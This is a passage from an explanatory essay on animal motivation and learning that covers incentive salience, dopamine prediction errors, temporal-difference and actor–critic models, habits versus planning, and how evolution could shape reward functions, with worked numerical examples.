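According to Berridge and Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, "wanting" depends on large and robust brain systems that include the chemical messenger dopamine, while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile systems and does not need dopamine. In their theory, the pull of a cue depends on both the animal's current state and what it has learned. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to Frederick Toates in the 1980s. Toates started from the observation that warmth feels better when we are cold and food tastes better when we are hungry, and suggested that bodily states affect learned cues in a similar way.

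*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* turned this into mathematics. For a cue that had been unpleasant, and leaving out any rewards that come later, the model amounts to:

pull of the cue now = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) represents the animal's current state. If that state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the cue keeps its learned value. In an example with invented numbers, the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If salt shortage raises κ to 150, its natural logarithm is about 5, and adding this to the learned value gives a pull of +3. The rat now approaches a lever it used to avoid, although the lever's learned value has not changed.

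The formula doesn't explain why κ would apply only to cues for salt. If it applied to every cue, the value of the lever that signalled nothing would have risen from 0 to 5, making that lever attractive too. The salt lever must therefore bring the taste of salt to mind before the rat's state can act on it. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and argue that the rat remembers the saltiness and generates a new value for it on the spot. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* also supports a cue-specific effect, as hunger changed the responses of dopamine cells in mice differently for food cues and water cues.

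The role of dopamine in salt appetite is less certain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to the theory of "wanting", had no effect on salt appetite. This result doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, though dopamine might still act elsewhere in the brain or matter more for cues than for salt itself.

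### Why there must be two routes

Balleine's rats did not adjust to a new level of hunger until they had eaten the food in that state, whereas the salt-deprived rats adjusted before tasting anything. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on LessWrong, presents these results as an apparent contradiction. They are compatible if drives affect conditioned responses immediately, by changing how attractive a cue is, but affect goal-directed actions through a stored value, which the animal usually has to update by consuming the outcome.

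Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt did not take actions that would have got them some until they had tasted it in that state. The same need therefore changed responses to a cue at once, but changed goal-directed actions only after tasting. This is better evidence for two routes than a comparison between salt and sugar, because salt might be a special case, since a severe shortage of it is dangerous and evolution may have provided for it.

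Other salt-deprived rats did immediately press a lever that had previously given them salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* treats such responses as evidence that salt-seeking actions can change without new learning. But a lever that delivers salt also signals salt, so these rats may have been drawn to it as pigeons are drawn to a lit key. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, likewise argue that drives influence instrumental behaviour through two processes, one of which relies on cues the animal associates with the reward.

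Both routes can operate within a single sequence of actions. Baltz and colleagues measured presses on the left lever, the first step in the sequence, because earlier research had found that general changes in motivation affect the first step less than the last, which comes just before the reward. Dickinson likewise walked to the melon stall because of the value he remembered, and the sight of the melon then put him off directly.

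Because it has two routes, an animal can work for something and then reject it, and *Preference vs Aversion* asks how the two routes come to agree. Incentive learning is a plausible answer. Each time an animal consumes something, its bodily reaction corrects the stored value, so in a familiar environment the value and the reaction will rarely differ much. An animal that relied only on the direct route would avoid such mistakes, but it could do little except approach or avoid whatever signalled a reward. Stored values let it compare outcomes that are not in front of it, choose the action that leads to the better one, and perhaps come to value new ends.

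### Does the animal have to feel anything?

Burton and Balleine's fifth link is the hardest to test. The experiments show that an animal usually has to consume an outcome before a new bodily state changes what the animal will do to get it, but they don't show that this works through a feeling.

"Emotional response" is hard to define. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, recommend that researchers use objective definitions and set aside, for now, what animals consciously experience. They discuss Edmund Rolls's definition, in which emotions are states produced by rewards and punishers, and a reward is anything an animal will work for. A rat that works for sugar then has an emotional response to it by definition, so the response can't explain why the rat works. Burton and Balleine need a response that researchers can identify without relying on whether the rat works for the food, such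 as the mouth movements rats make to pleasant tastes, though a rat might make those movements without feeling anything.

Alternatively, consumption may matter only because it provides information. A rat that has never eaten pellets when full doesn't know what they are worth in that state, so it has to rely on the value it learned when hungry. Robinson and Berridge describe in these terms the failure of salt-deprived rats to act. A planner without feelings would make the same mistake if it lacked the same information.

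Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, offer another account without a separate felt step. They propose that the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and classical conditioning, gives outcomes a value that depends on the animal's internal state. The nucleus accumbens combines this value with others, including novelty, and helps to select a goal. This account can explain why an animal might pursue something it can't consume. But if the animal's current state set a goal's value directly, Balleine's rats should not have needed to eat the food again. To explain why they did, the account would need an additional learning step.

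In the orbitofrontal experiment, the mice changed how they licked but not how they pressed, which shows that a change in how an animal responds to sugar is not enough to change its later actions. This is compatible with Burton and Balleine's chain, in which storing the value is a separate step. The experiment doesn't show whether the response is necessary for later actions to change.

The salt experiment could be adapted into a better test. When the salt lever appeared, more than 80 per cent of the salt-deprived rats made the mouth movements of "liking" before any salt had reached their mouths. If an emotional response updates the stored value, seeing this lever might be enough to make a rat work for salt at another lever without tasting salt first. If the rat needs information from the taste, seeing the salt lever should make no difference.

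## Reinforcement learning as a model of the transition, 1972 to the present

Apart from Hull's, most of the theories so far were stated only in words, which makes it hard to tell exactly what each kind of learning contributes. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that grew partly out of research on conditioning, studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to get more reward. Its methods are precise enough to run on a computer, so a researcher can start with a simulated rat that has only reflexes, add one kind of learning at a time, and see what the rat can then do.

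The simulated rat needs a reward function. Here it gives 1 for a drop of sugar solution and 0 for everything else. (Where an animal's reward function comes from is a separate question.)

At first the rat has only fixed responses. It licks when sugar touches its tongue, and it walks towards the smell of food. It may bump into the lever while exploring, but the sugar that follows does not make it more likely to press the lever again.

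### Learning to predict

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how much an animal learns each time an outcome follows a signal. For a single signal, it amounts to:

new V = V + α(r − V)

V is the reward the signal predicts, r is the actual reward, and α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the **prediction error**.

Suppose the click of the pump always comes just before the sugar, and α is 0.2. V starts at 0, so the first error is 1 and V rises to 0.2. The second error is 0.8, which takes V to 0.36. After ten pairings V is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Learning is fast at first and slows as the prediction improves. Starkweather and Uchida point out that it stops unless something violates the prediction. If the rat's innate licking now depends on V, the rat will lick at the click, as Pavlov's dogs salivated to a metronome.

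When several signals come together, the rule adds up their predictions, and the same error changes each of them:

change in each V = α(r − sum of all the Vs)

This explains a result called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, followed by the same food, and the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. With the numbers above, the light already predicts 0.89, which leaves an error of only 0.11 for the two signals to share. The sound therefore never gets above about 0.05. If the two had started together from zero, each would have reached 0.5. A theory in which learning depended only on the number of pairings would not predict this difference.

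However, the rule treats each trial as a single event. If a light comes before the click, and the sugar follows only the click, the rule gives the light no value because no reward directly follows it, yet animals do learn about such signals.

### Learning before the reward arrives

In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method that overcomes this limit, **temporal-difference learning**. It updates a prediction at every moment, using the next prediction as well as any reward:

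δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error, and r is the reward the agent receives between one moment and the next. V now stands for all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step further away is worth nine-tenths as much.

Suppose a light comes on, then a pump clicks, then sugar arrives. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.2. On the first trial, only the click gains value, rising to 0.2. On the second trial, the change from light to click produces an error of 0.2, because the click now has value and the light doesn't. This error raises the light's value to 0.04. After ten trials, the click's value is 0.89 and the light's is 0.62, although sugar has never directly followed the light.

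Correcting an earlier guess with a later one can help even early on, when both are bad, because the later guess takes account of what has happened in between and so tends to be better. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, compares this to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The idea is older than its name, and Sutton traces it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position using its evaluation of the next.

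### Dopamine and the prediction error

The formula later turned out to match recordings from monkeys' brains. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a task in which a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Electrodes recorded the activity of single cells that release dopamine.

- **Before training**, most of the cells fired a short burst when the juice arrived. Nothing had predicted the juice, so the formula gives a positive error.
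- **After several days of training**, the cells fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. The monkey could not predict when the light would come on, but the light predicted the juice, so the error had moved to the light.
- **When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice**, the cells fired less than usual at exactly the moment when the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing else marked the time. The formula gives a negative error here.

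Cells that simply registered juice would have kept responding to it, and would not have stopped firing when it failed to appear. There is also some evidence that dopamine contributes to learning. Schultz and colleagues cite experiments in which rats given drugs that block dopamine's effects were slower to learn to press a bar for food.

The formula did not match the cells' firing perfectly. When juice came half a second late, firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. When juice came half a second early, firing rose on its arrival but did not dip at the usual time. The simplest version of the formula predicts a dip in both cases, because it still predicts juice at the usual time. The formula fits if the early juice cancels that prediction.

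Schultz and colleagues also pointed out that the signal is a single number, which is the same for different kinds of reward, so an agent that learned from this signal alone might learn to approach food when thirsty. Few of the cells responded to signals of unpleasant events, so animals may have to learn about those in some other way. The cells also fired at new objects, at least the first few times they were presented.

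Later work has given this response to novelty more importance. *Seeking motivation and reward* (2022) reports that injecting amphetamine, which increases dopamine, into the ventral striatum made animals work harder to see striking visual stimuli. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor reduced rodents' preference for new things over familiar ones. Dopamine may therefore affect how strongly an animal seeks something now as well as what it learns for next time, as the theory of "wanting" also holds. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, cite a different objection from recent work, that learning from one signal broadcast throughout the brain is not biologically realistic in its standard form and that local changes between cells could achieve much the same result.

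Despite these challenges, many dopamine cells in the recordings still seem to carry something close to a prediction error. But they probably serve other functions too, and the brain need not use the error exactly as the formula describes.

### Predictions that train actions

The simulated rat can now predict sugar, but it still can't learn how to get it. An **actor–critic** system adds this ability. Its critic learns predictions, and its actor selects actions. Barto divides the critic into a fixed part, the reward function, which gives each event the value that evolution has "wired in", and a part that learns V by temporal differences.

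The actor stores a strength, m, for each action in each situation. A common rule for choosing is:

probability of an action = eᵐ for that action ÷ the sum of eᵐ for all available actions

The rat therefore usually takes the strongest action but sometimes tries others. After each action, the critic's error changes the strength of that action and no other:

new m = m + ζδ

where ζ (zeta) is the actor's learning rate. An action that turns out better than the critic predicted becomes stronger, one that turns out worse becomes weaker, and one that turns out as expected stays the same.

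Suppose the rat has learned that the click predicts sugar, so the click has a value of 0.89, and the rat then happens to press the lever, which makes the pump click. If the lever has no value yet, δ is 0 + 0.89 − 0, or 0.89. With ζ at 0.2, the strength of pressing rises by about 0.18 before the rat tastes anything. Dayan and colleagues note that real animals similarly learn to press a lever that turns on a light they associate with food, even if pressing never brings food.

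A critic also helps when the reward comes long after the action that mattered. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, when it is hard to tell which step was the mistake. With a good critic, the predicted reward falls as soon as the rat takes the wrong turn, and this prediction error weakens the rat's tendency to turn that way again.

William James could not explain how an animal might come to perform an act that was never instinctive. An actor–critic can learn any movement the rat is able to make, provided the rat tries it at least once. It would pass Grindley's two-way test, in which guinea pigs learned to turn their heads in whichever direction earned carrot. But the rat learns only a strength for its tendency to press, and that number does not represent the sugar. Bornstein and Daw (2011) say in *Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia*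 that the actor–critic captures the distinction between classical and instrumental conditioning, but that psychologists have long divided instrumental learning further, into habits and goal-directed actions.

### The same lever press with and without a model

The difference is easiest to see in a simpler agent, which stores the expected reward for each action directly. This quantity is usually written Q:

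new Q(press) = Q(press) + α(r − Q(press))

After ten rewarded presses with α at 0.2, Q(press) is about 0.89. The experimenter then makes the sugar worthless while the rat is away from the lever. The reward function now gives 0 for sugar, but Q(press) changes only after a press, so it is still 0.89 when the unrewarded test begins. It falls to 0.71 after one press and 0.57 after two. It would fall the same way for a rat that still liked sugar, since that rat gets none in the test either. The two rats would press equally, which experimenters take as the mark of a habit. An agent that relies on stored values like this is **model-free**.

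A **model-based** agent learns what each action leads to, and separately what each outcome is worth. It then works out the value of an action when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = the sum, over every possible next situation s′, of T(s, a, s′) × the value of the best action in s′

T(s, a, s′) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The chain of situations ends with an outcome, whose value is its worth, R.

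The model-based agent can learn T with the same kind of error rule. If it starts with a probability of 0 that pressing produces sugar, ten presses raise that probability to 0.89. While sugar is worth 1, the agent calculates the value of pressing as 0.89 × 1, the same value the model-free agent has stored, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart during training. Once the model-based agent learns that sugar has become worthless, it calculates the value of pressing as 0.89 × 0 = 0, even before the first test press.

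In these terms, a rat has to learn R, and it does so through incentive learning, usually by eating the food in its new motivational state.

Changing what an action does distinguishes the two agents less clearly than the unrewarded devaluation test, because both would need new experience to adjust. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that rats should respond to such a change if they have learned what their actions lead to, but a model-free agent can adjust too. When Hammond made water just as likely without a press, the stored value of not pressing would gradually have risen to match that of pressing, leaving no reason to press.

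A learned model also explains latent learning in Tolman and Honzik's maze. During the ten days without food, a model-free agent would have stored a value of 0 for every part of the maze. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, the first reward would then change only the value of the last step before the food. A model-based agent could learn the layout without reward and use all of it as soon as it knew where the food was.

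### Which system should be in control?

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), argued that an animal benefits from having habits even though planning is much more flexible, because each method is more accurate in some circumstances. A planner makes good use of limited experience, because anything it learns about one step immediately affects the value of every earlier step. But planning takes a lot of computation. With three possible actions at each step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. An animal has to take shortcuts, and the resulting errors add up with each step. Stored values take longer to become accurate, but they are easy to look up.

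In their model, each system estimates the value of an action and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the less uncertain estimate guides the choice. They also assumed that the world might change, so old experience gradually loses relevance and neither system's estimates ever become completely certain. When they simulated a rat that pressed a lever and then went to a food cup, the planner's estimates were more certain at first. After long training, the stored value of the lever press was more certain, and devaluing the food no longer affected pressing.

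The model also predicts two cases in which habits should not form. Going to the food cup is only one step from the reward, so planning it takes little calculation and the planner stays in control. When two actions earn two foods, the simulated rat's experience is spread over more possibilities, which favours the planner because it learns more from limited experience. Real rats trained extensively on two actions for two foods do remain sensitive to devaluation. The evidence for the food cup is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues show, the effect of devaluation was reliable only when they combined the healthy rats with two groups that had brain damage.

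Studies of brain damage in rats provide some support for two separate systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, lose their sensitivity even after moderate training. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) includes a summary of these experiments, which shows that damage to the prelimbic cortex matters only if it happens before training. The rat seems to need this area to learn the task but not to use what it has learned, so it would be too simple to say that the prelimbic cortex does the planning. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum or the core of the nucleus accumbens matters whether it happens before or after training.

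Mannella and colleagues also show that a rat might respond to devaluation without searching through the results of its actions. In their model, seeing a lever reminds the rat of the food that pressing it has earned and of that food's current value, which helps the rat select a goal. This could explain why a rat with two levers avoids the one for the devalued food. It would not be enough by itself to explain the behavior of the rats that pushed a hanging pole, because they saw the same pole whichever food they were working for.

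Daw and colleagues suggest that in incentive learning, tasting the food again makes the planner more certain of what the food is worth, which lets it take over from the stored values. If so, rats whose habit system no longer works should not need to taste the food again. On the usual account, they would still need to, because they have not yet learned its new value.

The theory's simulations do not explain why rats form habits more readily on interval schedules, because the simulated tasks were too simple to include different reward schedules. The amount of noise in planning was also an assumption, and without that assumption the lever press might never have become a habit.

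### When innate approach costs food

Pigeons kept pecking a lit key even when every peck cancelled their grain. A good planner or a good model-free learner would instead learn that waiting brings a reward of 1 and pecking brings 0, and would nearly always wait.

Dayan and colleagues explained the pigeons by adding an innate tendency to approach whatever predicts reward. Their simulated bird learns the value of waiting, q(wait), and of pecking, q(peck), as well as v, the average reward that follows the light. All three come from the same kind of error rule as before. The bird then chooses as follows:

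probability of waiting = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q(wait) − q(peck)) − ωv])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The number μ (mu) sets how consistently the bird chooses the stronger option, and ω (omega), between 0 and 1, is the weight of the innate tendency. The more reward the light predicts, the more strongly the bird is drawn to peck it.

After enough training, q(wait) is 1 and q(peck) is 0. Because grain comes only when the bird waits, v settles at the probability of waiting. Solving the equation with μ at 5 gives these results:

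| Weight of innate approach (ω) | Trials on which the bird gets grain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

In the last row, the learned values favour waiting by 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. The innate tendency favours pecking by 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.30, so the bird pecks on most trials and loses more than half its grain, even though it has learned the correct value of both actions.

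The bird doesn't lose all the grain, because pecking makes the light less attractive. If the bird pecked every time, the light would stop predicting grain and v would fall to 0. The bird would then wait on 73 per cent of trials, the grain would return, and the light would become attractive again. This could explain why the pigeon that Heyes and Dickinson described repeatedly stopped pecking and started again, although Dayan and colleagues did not simulate such swings.

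Dayan and colleagues extended the idea to a simulated maze with food in one place and, in another, a light that the agent associated with food. As they increased ω, the light bent the agent's path and eventually drew the agent in from almost anywhere. They compare this to Wolfgang Köhler's observation that dogs released far from a fence ran round it to food on the other side, but dogs released close to it ran straight at the food and got stuck.

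*Action versus valence in decision making* (2014) reports that people also learn less well when the correct response conflicts with their innate one. Brain activity in those experiments showed no sign of two separate systems, so the conflict may not be between distinct parts of the brain.

The innate and learned systems in this model use the same reward, unlike in theories where short-term desires compete with long-term plans. The innate system has only a few actions available, mainly approach and withdrawal. The model's main weakness is that Dayan and colleagues chose the weight ω themselves. The model shows how an animal can act against values it has learned correctly, but it can't predict how much grain a particular pigeon will lose. They suggest that evolution may largely set the weight, and that experience might also change it.

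### One learner that produces both habits and cue effects

If an animal has several systems, something has to decide between them. Okitsu and Sakai avoid this by using a single agent that plans a few steps ahead and then relies on a stored value for everything after that:

Q(now, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(the situation after that)

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards the agent predicts for its next three actions, and it chooses the best sequence of actions it can find. Going to the lever, going to the food cup and eating takes three actions. The agent learns to predict the next situation with a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and it learns V by temporal differences.

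The predictions of the next few steps become accurate quickly, while V takes much longer. In an invented example, V is 0.1 early in training and 1.0 late, and γ is 0.9. Food worth 1 on the third action contributes 0.81 to the value of going to the lever. Ignoring the cost of moving, that value is about 0.88 early in training and 1.54 late. If the food becomes worthless, the 0.81 disappears, so the value drops by 92 per cent early in training but only by 53 per cent late.

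Okitsu and Sakai simulated between 1 and 40 half-hour training sessions and found that devaluation had less effect after longer training. This effect did not require a mechanism for switching the agent from one system to the other.

The agent also reproduces an effect called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. A rat learns that a tone predicts pellets and, in separate sessions, that pressing a lever earns pellets. When the tone later sounds while the lever is available, the rat presses more, although it has never pressed during the tone. In the model, the tone and the lever both predict pellets, and the agent adds the two predictions. A tone that predicts a different food has less effect. The agent shows transfer only if it plans far enough ahead to reach the food.

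More training with the lever increased the effect, but too much training with the tone reduced it, because the tone then drew the agent to the food cup and away from the lever.

If the effect depends on a predicted outcome, it should disappear when that outcome loses its value. Experiments have given conflicting results. In one, people who had eaten their fill of popcorn or Smarties still responded to signals for that snack. In *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025), 41 people played stockbrokers who earned three invented currencies by pressing different buttons. Seeing a shape that signalled a currency made them press the button for that currency more. After one of the currencies became worthless, its shape no longer had this effect. The results may differ because money can lose all its value at once, whereas someone who is full may still like popcorn a little.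 Eder and colleagues had expected more activity in a brain region involved in self-control when people saw the shape for the worthless currency, but found less. This suggests that people were not simply overriding an urge to press.

A single learner is simpler than two learners and a mechanism for choosing between them, but Okitsu and Sakai's simulations made some of the problem easier. They set the devalued food's value to −1, so the agent never had to learn it through incentive learning. They also fixed in advance how far the agent plans ahead, which affects how habitual it becomes. Most importantly, their agent approaches the food cup because getting there early lets it eat sooner. If it learned that approaching cancelled the food, it should stay away. The model therefore explains why animals approach signals when this is useful or harmless, but probably not why some pigeons keep pecking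 when pecking loses them grain.

Ghirlanda and colleagues go further, with an agent that has no model of which events follow which. It learns only the value of each stimulus and of each response to it. They argue that this is enough to reproduce autoshaping, transfer and some effects of devaluation, which depend on the training procedure and on how close the response is to the reward. But unlike the simulated planner, the agent can't combine an unchanged belief about pressing the lever with a new value for sugar.

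### Mechanisms and tests

"Yes" in this table means the mechanism can produce the behaviour, which does not prove that animals use it. The entries for the two prediction rules assume that a prediction triggers an innate response, such as licking or pecking.

| Mechanism | Learns about a signal that comes before another signal | Learns whichever of two opposite movements earns reward | Stops at once when the food becomes worthless | Works harder for a food when a cue signals that food | Keeps pecking when this costs food |
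|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reflexes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rescorla–Wagner rule | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Temporal-difference learning | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Actor–critic | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Planning with a learned model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it knows the food's new value | Not by itself | No |
| Learned action values plus innate approach (2006) | Not simulated | Yes | No | Not simulated | Yes |
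| Short plans plus stored values (2026) | Yes | Yes | Mostly after short training, less after long training | Yes | Probably not |

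## Where the reward function comes from, 1987 to the present

In a reinforcement-learning simulation, a programmer decides that sugar is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but nobody does this for a real rat. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) calls this problem the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but an animal receives only sights, tastes and other sensations from the world, so its own brain has to turn the taste of an apple into a reward.

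The obvious explanation is that natural selection favoured brains that treat some sensations as good and others as bad. It is less clear why an animal should inherit values but have to learn how to act on them, since selection could presumably also produce the movements for getting food, as it did in spiders.

### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896 Lloyd Morgan and the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin both proposed that learning could influence the course of evolution, even though animals don't pass on what they learn. If survival depends on a difficult skill, animals born with part of it will learn the rest more easily and leave more offspring. Over many generations, more and more of the skill can become innate. This process is now called the **Baldwin effect**.

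In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested the idea with simulated organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections. Each connection had its own gene, which either fixed it as present or absent or left it as a switch for learning to set. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) arrangements helped an organism reproduce, and getting 19 connections right was no better than getting none right. Each organism repeatedly tried random settings for its switches and kept the settings if they produced the correct arrangement.

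Without learning, the simulated population never solved the problem. Nearly all the organisms were equally unfit, so selection had almost no differences to act on, and any organism with the right genes would probably have lost the combination when it mated. With learning, the population found the answer after far fewer than a million organisms. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each try. With fifteen correct genes and five switches, the chance is 1 in 32, so it tends to succeed sooner. A partial set of correct genes therefore became useful, and selection could add to it. Selection did little to replace the last few switches, because an organism with only three of them already succeeds on one try in eight.

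Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case, and they accept that the effect matters little if evolution could easily have found the skill without learning. To keep the correct settings, an organism also had to recognise that it had found them. Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that this ability must exist before learning can help.

### Creatures that inherit an evaluator

David Ackley and Michael Littman built a version of this ability into simulated creatures in 1991. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each had two small neural networks. The action network chose which way to move, and learning could change it. The evaluation network rated the creature's current situation. The creature inherited this network, which stayed the same for life. The creature learned from changes in the rating:

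reward = rating now − rating a moment ago

Suppose a creature rates open ground at 0.4 and a spot beside a plant at 0.7 (the numbers are invented). If it sees a plant to the north and steps north, its reward is the increase in rating, 0.3, and it becomes more likely to do the same next time. It learns to approach plants, although its genes specify only the ratings. A creature with the opposite ratings would learn to avoid plants and would probably starve before it could reproduce, so selection can improve the ratings over generations.

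Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but they published no statistical tests and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each type of creature. A trial ended when the whole population died or after 2,000 steps.

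| Type of creature | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Evolution and learning together did best, but this only weakly supports the idea that an evolved evaluator makes learning useful. Creatures that learned but inherited nothing did almost as well, even though selection could not have shaped their ratings. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave selection too little time to work.

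### Rewards that serve fitness

Learning can work against evolution if the rewards are wrong. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could choose whether to mate. When energy was the only reward, the agents learned to stop mating. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem.

Selection favours fitness, but a learning agent can end up fitter if its reward function also rewards other things. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested many possible reward functions by giving each one to a learning agent in a simulated world and measuring the agent's fitness over its lifetime. In one world, food and water were in different places, and food relieved the agent's hunger only if it wasn't thirsty. Fitness depended only on how much of its life the agent spent not hungry. Yet the best reward functions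 also rewarded not being thirsty, and agents with these rewards spent less of their lives hungry than agents rewarded only for relieving hunger.

Water had value in this world only because it made food useful. An agent with unlimited time and perfect learning could have discovered this, but a real learner has one short life, and rewarding it for finding water saves it from having to learn the connection to food. Evolution can therefore turn a means to reproduction into an end for the animal. This explains why an animal can want food, water and sex without any idea of reproductive success.

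In these experiments, a researcher still compared the reward functions and picked the best ones. The simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) removes that step. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function, and its chances of reproducing and dying depend on its age and energy, so rewards that help a population grow should spread.

### Why some steps become innate and others stay learned

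Animals inherit some movements as well as values, and many skills are a mixture of innate and learned parts. The model in *Not so Basic Instinct* (2026) deals with skills made up of several steps, such as picking up a nut, carrying it to a flat rock, putting it down, picking up a stone and hitting the nut. It treats these as "behavioural hypercycles", by analogy with groups of molecules that help one another to multiply. Each step is useless without the others. A gene that makes one more step innate will spread if

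B·q^(N−m−1)·(1−q) + l(q) > g

where

- B is the gain in fitness from completing the whole skill
- N is the number of steps, and m is how many of them are already innate
- q is the probability that an animal learns any given step that isn't innate
- l(q) is the cost of learning one step, in time, energy and risk
- g is the cost of encoding one step in the genes.

The first term is B times the increase in the chance of completing the skill when one more step is innate. With m innate steps, an animal has to learn the other N − m, and it learns them all with probability q^(N−m). Making one more step innate raises this probability to q^(N−m−1).

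Suppose B is 10, q is 0.8 and N is 5. When no steps are innate, the first term is 10 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.82. With one innate step it is 1.02, and with three it is 1.6. Each innate step increases the benefit of making the next one innate, because fewer other steps might fail. This can produce a threshold. If learning a step lowers fitness by 0.2 and encoding it lowers fitness by 1.1, the first innate step won't spread, because 0.82 + 0.2 is less than 1.1. But if one step becomes innate by chance, the total for the next step is 1.22, and selection then favours making the rest innate too. Two species facing the same task could therefore end up with very different mixes of instinct and learning.

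This seems to contradict Hinton and Nowlan, who found little pressure to make the last few connections innate. The difference is in how reliably the animals learn. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had many tries and almost always succeeded when they had only a few connections left to learn. In the hypercycle model, an animal with one step left to learn fails a fifth of the time when q is 0.8. If q were 0.99, making that last step innate would add only 0.1.

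Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose an animal has a 90 per cent chance of learning each of four steps and a 50 per cent chance of learning the fifth. Making the hard step innate is worth about 3.3, compared with about 0.36 for an easy step, so the hard step should become innate first. The gain is this large only if the other steps are fairly easy. If all five steps have a 50 per cent chance, making one of them innate is worth only 0.31, because the animal will probably fail to learn at least one of the others.

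Grasping brings a benefit in every skill that uses it, whether the animal is handling nuts, branches or fleas, while the order of steps for cracking a nut helps only with nuts. The model therefore predicts that basic movements will tend to be innate and that animals will learn how to combine them. Rats partly fit this prediction, since many of the muscle activity patterns that make up their movements appear soon after birth and change little even when researchers prevent normal movement.

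The numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody has measured B or g for a real skill. The model can explain how a learned skill becomes an instinct, but it assumes that animals already have a reward function that makes the skill worth learning, and that whatever they find rewarding tends to increase their fitness.

### Reward as a return to balance

Water is worth more to an animal when it is thirsty, so the reward for each drop can't be fixed. Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2014 that the body has a set point, or ideal level, for each of its needs, and that reward is the reduction in the body's distance from those set points. Juechems and Summerfield explain the idea with a graph that has one axis for each need.

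Suppose a rat is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. By Pythagoras's theorem, its distance from the ideal state is √(3² + 4²), or 5. Drinking one unit of water reduces the distance to √(3² + 3²), or 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. Eating one unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²), or 4.47, for a reward of only 0.53, so the rat should drink. A second unit of water gives a reward of 0.64 and a third gives 0.44, so after a while the rat should switch to food. Once both needs are met, another unit of either would move the rat away from the ideal state and give a reward of −1.

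Hull had also explained reward as a reduction in need, but in his theory any need could drive any habit. In this account, the value of an outcome depends on which need it meets. It also explains why treating water as a fixed reward works so well in the laboratory. If a monkey is thirsty throughout a session and has no other pressing need, each drop reduces the distance by about the same amount.

One difficulty is that thirst fades before the body has absorbed the water, so the reward would have to be the reduction that the brain predicts, not one that has already happened. Another is that the formula gives the reward an animal receives when it eats or drinks, but the animal has to choose beforehand. Balleine's well-fed rats kept working for food until they had eaten it while full, so fullness alone did not lower the value they placed on it.

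It's also hard to say what shortage a kitten corrects by chasing a piece of string. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn additional set points for things such as financial stability, professional status and moral worth. But a theory that can add a set point for anything someone pursues explains very little unless it also predicts which set points people will acquire.

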